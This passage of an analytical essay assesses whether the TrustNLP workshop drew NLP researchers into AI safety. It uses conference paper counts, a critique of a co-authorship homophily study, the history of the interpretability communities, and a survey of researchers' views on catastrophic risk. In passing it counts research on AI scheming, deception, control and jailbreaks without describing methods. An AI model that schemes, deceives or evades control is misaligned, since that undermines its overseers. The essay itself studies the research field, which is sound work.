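Those conferences are much bigger than the workshop. ACL 2026 received 12,148 submissions and accepted 4,459 papers, with 2,296 in the main conference and 2,163 in Findings. That is about 109 times as many papers as in TrustNLP's proceedings that year.

ACL's 2026 call for papers also has an area for safety research, "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" (large language models), separate from "Ethics, Bias, and Fairness" and from interpretability. The area is new. *Area Keywords at ARR*, from the society's shared reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, lists 26 areas as of April 2024, and none is for safety. Red-teaming was then one of many keywords under language modelling.

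EMNLP's 2025 call for papers seems to be the earliest to include the new safety area, which is first on its list. The call was already circulating in February 2025 through LINGUIST List's *The 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing*. According to ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025), the reviewing system's editors and EMNLP's chairs updated the area keywords for the reviewing round that began in May. Authors could probably first submit to the safety area in that round, about four years after TrustNLP's first edition. That summer, ACL (2025) held a panel on LLM alignment and a keynote on it by Verena Rieser of Google DeepMind.

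The chairs have not published how many papers the safety area received in 2026. ACL used to publish such figures. Its *General Conference Statistics* for 2020 show 44 submissions and 13 acceptances in ethics, and 95 submissions and 29 acceptances in interpretability. If the 4,459 papers of 2026 had been divided evenly among the 34 areas in the call, safety would have had about 131, more than three times as many as TrustNLP's whole proceedings. Areas differ a lot in size, so this is only a rough guide.

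The chairs did give figures for the 2026 special theme, explainability, which drew 124 submissions. ACL accepted 29 of them for the main conference and 27 for Findings. The theme could also explain the jump in explainability papers at TrustNLP, which met at ACL that year. It may have encouraged more people to write such papers, and some of the 68 that ACL didn't accept could have reached the workshop through its fast track, though nobody has published how many did.

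*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) has better figures for the years before the safety area existed. The researchers searched the abstracts of papers at ACL conferences and workshops from 2020 to 2024 for "safe" and "safety". They read nearly 300 papers and discarded 28% as unrelated to the safety of language models. The yearly totals for the rest were 7, 11, 13, 34 and 153.

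The number of safety papers at ACL venues more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, while TrustNLP had three papers labelled as safety in each year. The two counts use different definitions, and some of the rise may come from authors putting a newly fashionable word in their abstracts. Even so, if TrustNLP had been leading the field into safety, its count should have grown by 2024.

Workshops of all kinds published about 40 of the safety papers that Yong and colleagues counted over five years, fewer than a fifth of the total. They published 25% of the papers on a single language other than English, compared with 17% of English-only papers. Yong and colleagues suggest that work on other languages may face a higher barrier at the big conferences. TrustNLP has published some of this work, including a study of red-teaming in Polish in 2025 and one of safety tests for Arabic dialects in 2026.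 Publishing it could be a real but small contribution to safety research, though the researchers may have been working on safety already.

### Safety at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS

Research on AI safety also grew quickly at the machine-learning conferences. In 2026 a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning. It put 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, under AI safety. The yearly share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML because NeurIPS papers were not available.

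Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457 and adversarial robustness with 298. Topics more specific to alignment research had far fewer, with 34 papers on scheming and deception and nine on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers.

Each paper had to go into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. Papers on hallucination and bias therefore don't count as safety papers, whereas Yong and colleagues treated both as safety topics. Whether these topics count as safety makes a large difference for TrustNLP, as a recount of the 2026 papers using Gupta and colleagues' labels shows.

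| What counts as safety | TrustNLP papers, 2026 | Share of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Ethics and Safety only | 9 | 22% |
| The same, plus robustness | 15 | 37% |
| The same, plus robustness and explainability | 26 | 63% |
| Everything except papers solely on explainability or without a label | 32 | 78% |

The machine-learning classification would probably give a figure between 15 and 26. It counts adversarial robustness as safety but splits explainability between its safety and explainable AI classes. The paper on concepts inside language models would probably count as safety, and the one on fake reviews would not. The last row is roughly what Yong and colleagues' categories would include, although their search would have missed any paper without "safe" or "safety" in its abstract.

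Safety and robustness papers together made up 32% of TrustNLP's papers in 2023, 33% in 2024, 29% in 2025 and 37% in 2026. A workshop on trust should have a higher share than a general conference, so comparing trends is more informative than comparing levels. Over those four years, safety's share at the machine-learning conferences rose more than fivefold, while TrustNLP's changed little.

Most of the growth at those conferences came from outside the established safety organisations. The full text was available for 954 of the 999 safety papers from 2026. Of those 954, 150 (16%) had a verified tie, through an author's affiliation or the acknowledgements, to an organisation or funder on a list of those active in safety. In 2019, five of nine papers had such a tie. Over all the years, the most frequent lead organisations were MATS, which trains new safety researchers, with 48 papers; Mila, an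 academic institute in Montreal, with 46; and Google DeepMind, with 42. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers.

The 16% is a minimum, since the search covered only listed organisations, first-page affiliations and the opening of the acknowledgements. Some of the other 804 papers must come from university groups that have worked on safety for years. But many are very likely by mainstream machine-learning researchers who had recently taken up the subject and were publishing at conferences where TrustNLP has never met.

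## Whether researchers cross between the communities

Counts of papers can't distinguish a language researcher who takes up safety from a safety researcher who starts submitting to language conferences. Records of who works with whom come closer to showing the difference. Roytburg and Miller used such records to compare AI safety with AI ethics and concluded that the two communities rarely mix. Their figures support only a weaker conclusion, and TrustNLP is at most a tiny part of their data.

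### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve venues, four covering machine learning, five NLP, and three ethics or security. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and kept the papers that matched at least one. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then discarded papers that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

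Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of keywords from both lists. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between meant mixed. They labelled each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers together. For the network, they kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together.

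Their main result is a homophily of 83.1%, meaning that 83.1% of links join people of the same group. They describe these links as joining authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". But 2,328 of the 4,564 authors (51%) had a mixed label, so the result depends on how the analysis handled them.

The published percentages contain a clue. For safety authors, 73.5% of links went to other safety authors, and for ethics authors 68.2% went to other ethics authors. If these were the only two groups, there would be 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 safety–safety links for every link across the divide, and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 ethics–ethics links. Overall homophily would then be

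(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831

which is the published figure. The same calculation reproduces, to within 0.1 percentage points, the four other figures that Roytburg and Miller give for networks without the best-connected authors. So they almost certainly counted only two groups, and the mixed authors either dropped out or went into one of them.

Authors with mixed records can't all have dropped out of the network. Someone with only pure safety papers can't have written a paper with someone who has only pure ethics papers, so a network of such authors would have a homophily of 100%. The links between the two sides must involve authors with mixed records, whom Roytburg and Miller placed on one side by a rule they don't describe. Many of the authors treated as exclusive specialists had therefore worked on both subjects.

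The result is still well above the roughly 50% that random pairing would give. Some of the excess is automatic, though, because the same papers supply both the labels and the links. Five researchers who write two papers on jailbreaks together become five safety authors joined by ten safety–safety links. Dividing NLP researchers into those who work on grammar and those who work on translation would probably produce high homophily too, even though there is no schism between them. Roytburg and Miller did not compare safety and ethics with any other pair of neighbouring subjects.

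Roytburg and Miller also built a second network, which links two papers if they share an author. Only 46.5% of the links from safety papers led to other safety papers, and the rest led to ethics papers. The researchers attribute this to a small number of authors who write both kinds of paper. The number may not be so small, since half of the repeat authors had written both.

However, a record can easily count as mixed. The safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", and the ethics keywords include "transparency" and "trustworthy AI", so a paper on jailbreaks that mentions trustworthy AI counts as mixed. Truthfulness, explainability and red-teaming are on the safety list, while gender bias, data privacy and hate speech are on the ethics list. Two TrustNLP organisers, Ninareh Mehrabi and Aram Galstyan, co-wrote a survey of bias that was one source for the ethics list. An author who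 had published only at TrustNLP, with one paper on truthfulness and another on gender bias, would appear to have crossed between the communities.

Roytburg and Miller also measured distance, as the share of author pairs connected by a chain of at most three, five or seven links.

| Maximum links | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
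| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

With the labels shuffled at random among the same authors, 21.5% of safety–ethics pairs were within five links of each other, compared with 16.9% under the real labels. This suggests some separation. But within five links, ethics researchers were even less connected to one another than to safety researchers, and within seven, the difference between cross-group and within-group pairs was no longer statistically significant. The pattern looks more like a dense safety network beside a scattered ethics one than like two closed groups.

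The claim that contact depends on a few people is even weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. With shuffled labels they were on 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from very prolific co-authors, whatever they study. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the top 1%'s share to zero, but it did the same in the shuffled network.

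It is unclear whether TrustNLP is in the data. Roytburg and Miller say in their methods that they include archival workshop papers, but in their limitations they say that the data do not capture work published in workshops. If TrustNLP is included, its 103 archival papers from 2021 to 2025 make up at most 1.6% of the total. The network also ignores the order of publication, so it can't distinguish an author who moved from ethics to safety from one who moved the other way.

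### How two groups of interpretability researchers met

The best-documented contact between NLP and alignment researchers was over interpretability, partly at BlackboxNLP. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that did similar work for years while largely ignoring each other.

NLP researchers were studying the internals of neural language models by 2016, and in 2020 ACL gave interpretability its own area at the main conference. That year Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image models, to distinguish it from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a decision. Researchers from that project moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. Their approach had been new in computer vision, but in NLP it continued existing work.

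Many people joined the alignment community from outside NLP, often because they feared that language models could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023, its members mostly shared results on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed academic publication altogether, arguing that it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know about the work.

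When mechanistic interpretability work began to appear at academic conferences, NLP interpretability researchers complained that it ignored theirs. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of research. Credit for a technique could also go to a later paper. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, attributed activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. The technique copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), mechanistic interpretability researchers replied to the complaints that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave.

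In 2023 BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to a panel on the divide. Nanda conceded there that they had made more effort with general machine-learning conferences than with specialised NLP venues. One deterrent was ACL's policy on preprints (papers posted online before review), which ACL changed in 2024.

Nanda also had a paper at the workshop that year, written with Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg and published in the proceedings edited by Belinkov and colleagues. It examined a neural network that plays the board game Othello. Earlier work had suggested that the network stored the board state in a form too complicated for a linear probe, which can only add up weighted internal values. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a linear probe worked if it classified pieces by whether they belonged to the player about to move, instead of by color.

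The choice of question matters because the players take turns, so "my piece" is black on one move and white on the next. If black is +1 and white is −1, a piece's colour is the mover's colour multiplied by +1 for the mover's own pieces and −1 for the opponent's. A linear probe can read either factor but can't multiply them. Once the three had found the simpler representation, they could control the network's behaviour by adding and subtracting internal values. Probing was a long-established method at BlackboxNLP, and in this case a prominent member of the other community used it and published the result there.

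The contact continued at BlackboxNLP (2025), which listed mechanistic interpretability first among its topics and ran a shared task on locating circuits, the groups of components that together produce a behaviour. One of the three contributed talks was about Circuit-Tracer, a software library whose four authors include Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic. Three posters were about sycophancy and one was about finding linguistic signs of misalignment. Bálint Gyevnár, co-author of the review *AI Safety for Everyone*, was one of the reviewers. Two of the seven references that BlackboxNLP (2026) listed for its reproducibility challenge were LessWrong posts.

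By November 2026, researchers from both traditions were writing together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability for AI safety and describes scattered research communities as increasingly converging under that name. Its co-authors include Saphra and the safety researcher Yoshua Bengio.

BlackboxNLP gave the two groups a place to meet, but probably wasn't the main reason they did. Saphra and Wiegreffe emphasise incentives. Students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability, and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on extreme risks, had given millions in grants for it. An NLP researcher could adopt the popular label and continue the same work. Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the NLP side and drew partly on social media posts, so their account of who ignored whom may favour their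 colleagues. Still, they name people, papers and a panel, which is much more evidence than anyone has offered for TrustNLP.

### Interpretability at TrustNLP

Mechanistic interpretability became prominent at TrustNLP only in 2026, three years after the BlackboxNLP panel. Gupta and colleagues describe new methods and findings, but no meeting between communities. Some of the work came from people who had already published at BlackboxNLP. Tanja Baeumel, Josef van Genabith and Simon Ostermann had a paper there in 2025 on why language models struggle to add several numbers at once. In 2026 they co-wrote a TrustNLP paper on steering across several languages. Steering means changing a model's internal activity to change its output. TrustNLP was a second venue for their interpretability research, so it can't have introduced them to the field.

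There is better evidence that methods have crossed. Roytburg and Miller recommended using mechanistic interpretability, which they describe as a safety technique, for the audits that ethics researchers want. The 2025 TrustNLP proceedings, published several months earlier, already contained similar work. Yi Yang and colleagues looked for bias in individual attention heads, the components that determine which other words a model draws on when it processes a word. Xin Xu and colleagues tried to remove stereotypes by editing the model itself. Both papers used tools familiar to alignment researchers to work on fairness, a TrustNLP topic since 2021.

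### Opinions on catastrophic risk in 2022

The idea that a workshop might draw NLP researchers into safety assumes that they weren't already concerned about it. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked them about this and other disputed questions in May and June 2022 (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). The main results cover 327 people, about 5% of those who had co-written at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years.

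Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed or weakly agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Respondents were split almost evenly on the importance of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can).

The wording makes the 36% hard to interpret. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% might still call it plausible. The statement also covers any decision by an AI system, including a false alarm from military software that nobody would describe as having goals of its own. People with strong opinions may also have been more likely to answer.

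The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what NLP researchers think now. But a sizeable minority of respondents already took catastrophic risk seriously when TrustNLP had held only one small edition, so the workshop could hardly have produced these opinions. Samuel Bowman, an established NLP researcher and one of the survey's authors, did safety research himself and was the lead author of the study of scalable oversight later that year.

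Impressions of what "NLP people" believe may also be wrong. Michael and colleagues asked survey respondents to predict one another's answers. The respondents greatly overestimated how many of their peers believed that benchmarks are useful and that larger models would solve practical problems.

### Speakers, organisers and authors

The keynotes at TrustNLP have moved closer to the subjects that AI safety researchers study. Gupta and colleagues mention two from the first editions. Wang warned about "Frankenstein datasets" in medicine, which people assemble from existing datasets and redistribute under new names, so that the same records can turn up twice. Yang discussed how much people trust AI-assisted writing. The speakers announced for 2025 included Eric Wallace of OpenAI, who works on secure and private machine learning; Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University and Google, who studies the inner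 workings of language models; and Niloofar Mireshghallah of the University of Washington, who specialises in privacy.

Neither these invitations nor the organisers' careers show that the workshop caused anyone to take up safety research. Organisers usually invite people who are already known for their work. Wallace had joined OpenAI before speaking at TrustNLP. Geva became a senior adviser on Barez and colleagues' survey after the keynote, but had been publishing on the internals of language models since at least 2022. The speakers may have influenced people in the audience, though nobody has published evidence that they did.

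Yang Trista Cao made the clearest move into a related job. The 2025 proceedings list Cao at the University of Texas at Austin, and ACL's 2026 call lists Cao in Amazon's Nova RAI group. But in 2022 Cao had published a paper on fairness metrics with five other people who have organised TrustNLP, including Rahul Gupta and Jwala Dhamala, both now at Amazon. That collaboration could explain the job just as well as the workshop could.

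Besides the three who left Amazon for Meta and Capital One, other organisers have changed jobs. By August 2026 Anubrata Das had left the University of Texas for Autodesk, which makes design software, and Yada Pruksachatkun, who helped edit the first proceedings, was at Salesforce. Christos Christodoulopoulos, another 2026 organiser, works at the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator. An employer's name doesn't show whether someone works on safety, and of these people only Cao has a new post that is clearly in a responsible-AI team.

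Authors would be a better test than organisers, since most of them had no part in setting the workshop's agenda. Stefan Arnold, whose later work is easy to trace, wrote about privacy at both TrustNLP and BlackboxNLP in 2023. In 2025 Arnold returned to BlackboxNLP with a paper, written with Rene Gröbner, that used steering to change how a model handles prepositional phrases. Safety researchers also use steering.
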